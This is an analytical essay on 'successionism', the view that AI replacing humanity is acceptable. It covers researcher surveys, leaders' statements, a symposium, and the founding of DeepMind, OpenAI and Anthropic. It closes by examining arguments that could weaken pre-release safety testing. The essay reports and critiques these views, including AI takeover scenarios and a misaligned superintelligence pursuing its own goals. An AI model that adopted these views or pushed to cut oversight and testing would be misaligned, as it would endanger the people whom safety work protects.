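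In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's 2026 paper, Häggström suggests that the least one could ask for is the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. This is only a guess, and the elderly and the very ill might answer differently. But if it is roughly right, a developer who goes ahead on Bostrom's reasoning is overriding people's wishes in the name of their interests.

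Kulveit made a similar criticism, and Bostrom replied that one can study which choice would serve people best without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the paper to justify a launch. The developer could answer that a delay is also imposed on people, including those who would gladly have accepted the risk and will die during the wait. The two are slightly different, because a launch exposes people to a new danger while a delay leaves them with one they already face. In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the surgeon still needs the patient's permission, even when operating is the better choice.

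## Who in AI development holds these beliefs, and how many

Thousands of AI researchers have answered survey questions about whether AI might wipe out humanity, but the evidence on whether they would approve consists of informal estimates, public statements and reports of a few private events. This evidence shows that some people who work on advanced AI would accept AI replacing humanity, but not how many.

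### Surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Each answered one of three similar questions about extinction. One version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered. The 1,321 people who received it gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports these figures. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers put the chance above 10%, according to the Grace team's paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

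Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading them because he thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey, but a weaker one to the concern that sceptics read the questions and declined, as Dietterich did. Grace adds, however, that only about 15% of those who looked at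 the questions left without answering any.

A survey from University College London seems at first to contradict Grace's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents named, in their own words, the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

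The two results are compatible, because someone can believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3.4% also covers only one of the 51 categories into which O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0%) were counted separately. Since one answer could go into up to three categories, the share that mentioned at least one of these dangers is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Grace criticises the London survey for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

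O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed. These respondents were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, at 5% compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable. The people who wanted speed and the people who had these worries may not have been the same, however. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a smaller survey of 475 AAAI members that asked more directly about priorities. Of those surveyed, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% chose the reverse. The 23% could include both successionists and scientists who are simply curious about how intelligence works.

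Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about views closer to these beliefs. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Someone who wants happy machines to inherit the universe has to believe this, but people can also believe it and only want software not to be mistreated. Safety researchers agreed with it most strongly, averaging 4.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.2 for people in industry. They were also the least inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". These results give no sign that concern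 for AI welfare makes people reckless, but a larger sample could easily change the averages, because only a handful of safety researchers and fewer than twenty people from industry responded.

None of these surveys measured approval of replacement, and no other survey of AI developers seems to have done so. Estimates of extinction risk are a poor substitute, because a researcher who puts the risk at 50% may be appalled by it, while a successionist who expects a gentle handover may put it at 1%.

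The extinction questions are relevant to another part of the charge, that developers knowingly risk catastrophe. If more than four in ten researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10% and still work on AI, then continuing despite a recognised danger is far too common in the field to be explained by a small group of successionists, even allowing for the many researchers whose projects have little to do with superintelligence.

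### Estimates by people in the field

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in 2024 that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He had talked to hundreds of colleagues, and many had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. Those conversations covered what the surveys left out, and people may admit to a colleague what they would not write on a form. But Critch did not pick the people he talked to at random or count their answers. He has worked on controlling AI since 2012, so he presumably meets an unusual number of people with strong opinions about extinction.

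Critch also describes six attitudes that can lead someone to accept replacement. Egoists and tribalists put their own goals, or their group's, ahead of humanity. Short-sighted people focus on a goal they will reach before the disaster. Misanthropes think humanity deserves to be destroyed, perhaps for harming the environment. "Sacrificial" transhumanists would give up humanity for a transhumanist future. Other people find it romantic to die out in favour of an AI they love, and still others see AI systems as our children and think parents should make way for them.

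Only some of these attitudes concern the far future. An executive who would endanger everyone to get rich could count towards Critch's 10% without having thought about posthumans. The share of developers who accept extinction because of beliefs about the far future must therefore be smaller than his total, whatever that total is.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attributes two more specific figures to Critch. About 5% of AI professionals would supposedly embrace human extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior. If the groups do not overlap, they make up 15% of the profession, which is more than the upper end of Critch's 2024 range for all motives together. *Suicidal Compassion* treats the 10% as utilitarians and suggests that utilitarian thinking is more common than accelerationism among the industry's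 leaders. The figure supports neither claim, because people can expect machines to be morally better than us without being utilitarians, and an estimate for AI professionals in general is very weak evidence about their leaders.

The AI Frontiers essay's evidence about the leaders is mainly their social ties. For example, Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of effective altruism's central organisations and now works at Anthropic. Effective altruists have also held senior alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people certainly know the arguments, but the essay concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. The concern is that they might accept some risk of extinction to avoid losing an enormous amount of future wellbeing. This is a prediction about a dilemma they have not yet faced, and a total utilitarian who was unsure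 what, if anything, machines experience would have strong reasons to choose caution.

David Price's 2025 essay in the *Wall Street Journal* is about people he calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and frequent critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that believers are few but occupy "stations of great influence". He gave no percentage. Landymore summarises the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Lanier has heard AI researchers complain that a "mind virus" makes people side with humans against AI. He does not name these researchers, so nobody can check how much influence they have.

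A company's leaders may hold a belief that is uncommon in the field. If five executives were drawn at random from a field in which 1% held it, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 5%. If 10% held it, the chance would be 41%. Executives are not drawn at random, though, and founders who met through the same mailing lists are likely to hold similar beliefs. Qureshi summarises a podcast guest's view that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their private beliefs may matter for the whole of civilisation.

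### What leaders have said

The leaders' hopes for the future fall roughly into four groups. Some want enhancement, in which people get better bodies and minds but stay human. Others want human minds to merge with machines, through implants or uploading. A third group hopes for coexistence with more capable AI, and a fourth hopes that AI will replace humans.

Amodei's tentative remarks about altering human biology and someday uploading minds belong mainly under enhancement. Altman belongs under merger because he has argued for joining with machines. Musk has also favoured merger. Sigal Samuel recalls in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that Musk said he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, to help humanity combine with AI.

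Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is the clearest case of someone who accepts AI replacing humanity. He received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in March 2025. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also said that if we really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for us to go, but he did not say that we are. As Landymore notes, Sutton does not run a large technology company or design its models, so he has no say over product launches.

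Google co-founder Larry Page had far more power. Max Tegmark recalls that at Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. That remark could describe digital life coexisting with humans or replacing them. Samuel describes Page's position more strongly, as the view that we should let digital minds take over. The evidence for either reading is other people's memory of what Page said at the party.

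Musk is the hardest to place because he has changed his tone. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader", a line Ginevra Davis quotes in *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine). *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in a post on 5 October 2026 he presented the same role as a possible success, though he remained concerned about safety.

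Musk's interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, helps explain the post. According to the Chinese account in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk doubted that humans could keep final control of machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. He expected such machines to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. He hoped that a curious AI that loved truth would consider human civilisation worth keeping.

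This is coexistence without human control. It supports reading the October post as acceptance of human disempowerment more than it supports Gary Marcus's reading of the post as readiness to replace humans. But chimpanzees are endangered, so the comparison may be less reassuring than Musk intended.

Several investors have associated themselves with accelerationism without saying what they think should happen to humans. Vox reports that Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Altman once told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", a boast about speed that could be a joke. Samuel connects Peter Thiel with the same circle because he favours "startup cities" outside existing governments' control, but this political view does not place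 him in any of the four groups.

### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025 Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reports in Vox that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US policy on AI.

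The audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk, in which he asked whether humanity is the best carrier of consciousness or whether AI could spread it further. Another speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, disagreed and said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was right, these views are rare outside the symposium.

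The guests also disagreed among themselves, as some were transhumanists and others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind altogether. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with us and then direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further, saying that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" humans not surviving at all, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

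That remark is better evidence than the guest list because someone employed in the industry made it to a journalist and gave a reason. The guest list shows only who was curious enough to attend, and Samuel and Carson were among those who did. Samuel nevertheless concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view", but a single event whose organiser chose the guests can't establish that.

Faggella held an earlier symposium at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. He told a reporter that it was about "posthuman transition", not about AGI as a permanent tool for humanity. He also said that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI (Tangermann, *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society). Faggella was describing his own event,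 so he may have exaggerated the guests' importance.

### How executives write about technology

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines AI leaders' published writing, using fixed rules to select texts and so avoid cherry-picking quotations. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 people with power over how companies fund, build and release AI, including Altman, Amodei, Musk and several venture capitalists. He then selected 14 texts that seven of them had published between 2017 and 2025, and looked for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems.

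Pérez-Urbina labelled the texts sentence by sentence. For example, a promise of utopia counted in favour of the doctrine, and a proposal to deal with some danger by non-technical means counted against it. He gave the most important kinds of statement double weight, adjusted for length, and subtracted the total against the doctrine from the total in favour. Suppose a text of 2,000 words contains six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that treat efficiency as the main goal, worth one point each. The text scores 16 points, or eight per thousand words, before he subtracts any points for statements against the doctrine.

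The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme in their one-sided enthusiasm. In ten of the 14 texts, the writer both promised something close to a utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. Writers often acknowledged risks, but frequently did so just before proposing more technology as the remedy. After ChatGPT launched, enthusiasm generally increased and writers' positions moved further apart.

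Amodei's two texts show why these scores need to be read cautiously. His 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored heavily against the doctrine. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was an example of what Pérez-Urbina calls benign techno-optimism, in which serious counterarguments temper very high hopes. Amodei may have become more optimistic between the two, but a speech about safety and an essay about benefits would probably score differently even if his views had not changed.

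More importantly for the causal claim, trust in technology is much broader than the beliefs at issue. A person can expect AI to end poverty and still want humans to stay as they are. Pérez-Urbina also left out tweets and other short texts, and most interviews. As a result, none of the 14 texts is by Musk, who is one of the 19 executives and whose views on succession have attracted so much attention.

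### Views that people may keep to themselves

Michael Druggan worked at xAI, Musk's AI company, and posted accelerationist opinions on X. Shortly afterwards he announced that he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". AI Frontiers, which describes the case, infers that AI companies see such opinions as a reputational threat, and that employees who share them have probably learned to keep quiet. One departure is weak evidence, but the incentive to keep quiet is plausible. It may be weaker for owners, since Musk wrote his bootloader post after Druggan had left.

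If believers do keep quiet, public statements will undercount them. Impressions from private gatherings will overstate how common they are, because those gatherings attract people who are already interested. The two sources can't be combined into a reliable estimate, and collecting more quotations would not change that. The surveys have better samples, but mostly from the wrong population. Of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and about two thirds of Field's were academics. The people who decide when to train and release the most powerful models work for a few companies, and nobody has published an anonymous survey of their views on replacement.

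Such a survey would have to ask separately whether respondents expect AI to replace humanity, whether they are resigned to it and whether they want it. The laboratory employee whom Ruxandra Teslo described was resigned to rule by AI but did not want it, and a single question about "accepting" AI's rule would group him with the cheerful researcher on the hotel balcony. The survey would also need to ask what respondents do at work, because a successionist who can approve a training run matters much more than one who designs billing software.

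## How far-future beliefs helped to found the laboratories

Far-future beliefs may have mattered most when a few people were deciding whether to start a laboratory and looking for funding, before there were any training runs to approve. People who expected superintelligence were among the first staff and funders of DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). Some hoped for a posthuman future and others feared that AI would kill everyone, and both the hope and the fear led people to build AI or fund it.

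### DeepMind

On Halloween 2009, the AI researcher Shane Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, hosted by the British transhumanist group UKH+. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg used his last slide to set out a vision of the early 2020s, which he called the Halloween Scenario. Within about a year, Legg had founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis.

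JPT's *DeepMind and Google* opens with Hassabis speaking about ways of building AGI at a conference in August 2010. The conference was the Singularity Summit, held annually by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and it was a good place to meet rich people who took AGI seriously. Hassabis wanted to meet Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, then about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in later rounds and eventually owned about 1% of the company.

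Some of the founders' hopes were ordinary ones that a person could hold without wishing to become posthuman. Hassabis told the *Observer* that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change and energy, according to an article carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. But all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, and Metz and colleagues write that they believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, because they aimed to reduce the technology's dangers without giving up its benefits.

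Without such beliefs, DeepMind would probably have started later, if at all. AI had disappointed people for half a century, and in 2010 few investors would pay for an attempt to build a machine that could do anything a brain could. Thiel's motives are less clear. He was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, and by late 2012 he would put in no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Those sound more like a venture capitalist's reasons than those of someone funding a vision of the far future. His fund also did well from the investment, holding 27% of the shares when Google bought DeepMind, compared with Hassabis's 21%, by the share counts in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Still, Thiel had to think AGI was worth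 a bet, and he met Hassabis through people who were preoccupied with it.

By 2012 AI had also become valuable to companies with no interest in the Singularity. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects such as flowers and cars with surprising accuracy. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, later a founder of OpenAI. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million, and Hinton responded by holding an auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft followed, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million so that the three could join Google. A search company can make money from better image recognition whatever its executives believe about a post-human future. Large companies would therefore have built strong AI laboratories without DeepMind, though perhaps with less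 interest in general intelligence.

The auction persuaded Hassabis to sell. He had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But he could not match the large companies' salaries, and he disliked raising money. Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout, but Google accepted their two conditions, that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board would oversee any AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $650 million.

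The founders' fears changed their decision about who would own DeepMind, and they made less money as a result. But the price was still almost 290 times Thiel's first investment, and the buyer, Google, was the company whose power over AI alarmed Musk and Altman the following year.

### OpenAI

Around 2012, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow, a risk Musk had not thought of. Musk then invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and he owned part of the company until Google bought it.

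At his birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, Musk argued with Larry Page about AI. According to Metz and colleagues, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital beings of the future.

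Musk gave a harsher version under oath in 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page answered this would be fine so long as AI survived. Tegmark's memory of the party does not settle whether Page had in mind humans merging with machines or dying out in their favour. Musk also had a reason to prefer the harsher version, because it made him the defender of humanity in a case about OpenAI's purpose.

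*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Musk telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, but emails suggest that the plan for the laboratory came first. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. On 24 June he sent an outline of the laboratory and its governance, and Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". Both exchanges are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages. Metz and colleagues date the quarrel later than these emails. If they are right, Page may have made Musk more determined, but he did not give Altman the idea.

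Altman's argument for building AI works only if it matters enormously who builds it first, as it would if the first AGI could settle humanity's future. A businessman who only wanted to compete with Google would have been less likely to propose, as Altman did that November, that the bylaws require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had done the most to spread this view of AGI. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, and a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *OpenAI Email Archives* recalls that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. Yudkowsky, who now wants governments to ban advanced AI, thus helped DeepMind find its first major investor and helped inspire its rival, OpenAI.

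In the emails, the founders worried as much about who would control AGI as about AGI escaping control. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and said they worried Musk might do the same. In the published emails from 2015, neither Musk nor Altman mentions posthumans or how many people might live in the far future. Their concern for humanity did not depend on total utilitarianism, since a dictator with an AGI would be bad for people alive today.

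OpenAI's mission also helped it hire people for less than they could earn elsewhere. In early 2016 the founding staff earned $275,000 a year plus a little Y Combinator stock, while Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million. But OpenAI still competed on pay. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised each salary by $100,000 the day after its launch.

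The donations were smaller than the announcement suggested. Musk had told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to the index of trial exhibits kept by Tech Emails. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI says that Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million, while other donors gave it over $90 million.

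That was enough to start a laboratory but not to keep up with Google. In emails released by OpenAI (2024), Sutskever explained in June 2017 that researchers could now spread one large experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the processors that train neural networks, so a laboratory needed a cluster ten to a hundred times larger than before to be competitive. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. In another of the emails, from January 2018, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By then the expectation of AGI was attracting people who wanted a return on their money and who did not necessarily share the founders' fears.

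The founders also wanted financial returns. When they negotiated over a for-profit company in the autumn of 2017, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, and OpenAI says he told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. Profit was therefore affecting the founders' judgement five years before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, although Torres has argued that it became a significant factor in the AI companies only after that release. Musk left in February 2018 after the others refused to give him control. That December, he told them that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft, which had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million in September 2016, invested $1 billion in 2019.

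The 2026 trial produced two opposed accounts of these events. Evidence submitted beforehand showed Musk and Altman agreeing in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to sour grapes and pointed out that Musk now had his own for-profit laboratory. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony because nobody wrote the early ones to win a lawsuit. But they are not neutral, since Altman was courting a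 billionaire who already feared AI and may have chosen arguments that would appeal to him.

If none of the founders had held these beliefs, Google would still have continued its AI research. It submitted 83 papers to a leading machine-learning conference for 2018, compared with 20 to 30 each from Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Sutskever, who left a well-paid job at Google, might have stayed there. Microsoft had bid for Hinton's group in 2012 and would presumably have found another way into the field. But there would probably have been no new laboratory whose declared purpose was to reach AGI before Google did, and Google might have been under less pressure to hurry.

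### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. He thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. According to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. About 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021, intending to build AI under the tight controls that effective altruists favoured.

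Their first investors came largely from the same circles. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led a first round of $124 million. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of effective altruism's main funders, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but also Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022, which raised $580 million, according to figures on effective altruism's discussion site, the EA Forum. Anthropic had only about 40 staff when it announced this round. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. He was the movement's best-known example of earning to give until FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

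In its first announcement, Anthropic said it would make large AI models more reliable, develop tools for understanding them and build human feedback into their development. It expected to concentrate on research at first. These plans give a fairly narrow reason for building a technology one fears. Researchers cannot study a large model's faults without having one, and Amodei's group had left GPT-3 behind at OpenAI. Metz and colleagues attribute a much broader reason to the worried founders of AI companies in general, the belief that "they alone can keep AI from endangering Earth".

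The group might have left OpenAI even without any fear of extinction, because a dispute over commercial direction is enough to split a company. But they would have had less reason to start a laboratory devoted to safety, and they would have needed other investors. The team behind GPT-3 could probably have found some, though ordinary venture capitalists would have been more likely to ask for a product soon. Belief therefore seems to have determined what kind of company Anthropic was at first. Its effect on whether Amodei and his colleagues kept building large models is less clear, since they were already doing so at OpenAI.

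### Fear, hope and corporate money

Page held the strongest posthuman hopes of anyone in these stories. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* says he reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". But he founded none of the three laboratories. He bought one after watching its software play Atari games, and Google had commercial reasons to want it. Approval of human extinction does not appear as a motive for founding any of the laboratories, so successionism explains very little about how the race began.

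Fear explains much more about why the laboratories were founded, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, though it was often mixed with hope. Musk told the jury that the aim of Neuralink was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis", which makes becoming posthuman a way to avoid being replaced. Altman's 2015 emails are about safety and giving individuals more power, but in July 2026 he said that we were now in the singularity and "I've been waiting for this my whole life" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). He said this after OpenAI had succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2015.

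People who were hopeful about AGI and people who feared it agreed that it was possible, might come soon and would change everything. Brennan found a similar shared premise beneath Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's opposite conclusions. This belief led a few people to treat AGI as the most important thing to work on when most of the field did not. It also meant that each new laboratory gave someone else a reason to start another. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with DeepMind's work, and Amodei's group founded Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI's direction. Each group could believe it was reducing the danger, even as the number of companies trying to build AGI increased.

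The believers' money was small compared with what followed.

| Laboratory | Early money | Large companies' money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | £1.4 million from Thiel and his firm (2010), with later rounds including Musk and Tallinn | $650 million purchase by Google (2014) |
| OpenAI | Under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors | $1 billion from Microsoft (2019) |
| Anthropic | $124 million (2021) and $580 million (2022), in rounds led by Tallinn and Bankman-Fried | $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google (by 2023) |

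The early funding mattered because few others would pay for AGI research at the time. It mattered most in 2010 and less with each later contribution, since by 2021 Google and Microsoft had been funding such research for years. Believers probably started the race some years earlier than it would otherwise have begun and made AGI its goal. They were not responsible for neural networks becoming useful, which would have drawn in the large companies anyway.

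The foundings also don't explain how the companies behaved afterwards. Musk and then Amodei left OpenAI, taking their particular fears with them, but the contract with Microsoft remained. When directors who no longer trusted Altman tried to remove him in 2023, pressure from investors and employees made them back down. Hassabis had needed a year's preparation and a conversation about chess to raise £1.4 million in 2010. In June 2026, two months before he began handing over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, he still expected AGI to transform the world. But he described AI as arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

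## How such beliefs could loosen caution inside a company

Suppose a safety team asks for three more months to test a model before the company uses it to build a more powerful one. A colleague might object that customers are waiting, but beliefs about the far future supply at least four other objections. The colleague might think that a fatal accident would matter less if worthwhile machines survived it, or that the promised benefits are too great to delay over some ordinary damage. They might also fear that a less careful company will use the three months to get ahead, or they might not want humans to stay in charge.

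### If worthwhile machines survive

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the ethics of many AI company employees could lead them to risk human extinction. His September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, *Suicidal Compassion*, criticises total utilitarianism, starting with its impartiality. Utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of wellbeing, so they have no basic reason to favour their own species or even their own children. Hendrycks mentions the philosopher Peter Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a physician who thought it a "failure of empathy" that he loved his daughter more than other children. Hendrycks acknowledges that utilitarians can reply that children do better when parents look after their own. A similar reply could justify favouring humans, but only while humans are the best available source of wellbeing.

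If AIs can feel pleasure, and get more of it than humans do from the same electricity, giving them the electricity produces more wellbeing. Critics of utilitarianism have long imagined a "utility monster", a being that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarianism would require giving it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, prefer the term "super-beneficiary". They describe a compromise in which such beings receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

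Hendrycks calls the human share a terrarium, but a ten-thousandth of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster is a billion stars. His better point is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. Humans would keep their billion stars only as long as much more powerful machines honoured the agreement.

Hendrycks also points to a distinction that people at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, sometimes made. "X-risk" meant a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs, while "hx-risk" meant a threat to humans specifically. He thinks the distinction served to play down human extinction. It could do that, but people also need it to argue that human extinction would be terrible even if machines flourished.

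The colleague could use it to argue against the three months of testing. If the tests mainly reduce the chance that the model kills everyone, and a flourishing machine civilisation would follow, someone who cares only about x-risk sees much less to gain from them. But this argument assumes that an AI that escaped control would be worth having. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of Hendrycks's essay among effective altruists, one participant objects that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue "whatever arbitrary inscrutable goals it has" rather than human or AI wellbeing. Anyone who wants happy machines therefore still has to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

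Another participant replies that a misaligned AI that aimed to maximise its own wellbeing might do that very well, and also wipe out humans. This is possible, but the colleague would have to be almost certain of it, because even slight doubt about the successors gives a total utilitarian a reason to wait. The tests would also show the company what kind of AI it had built.

### If the future seems to excuse present damage

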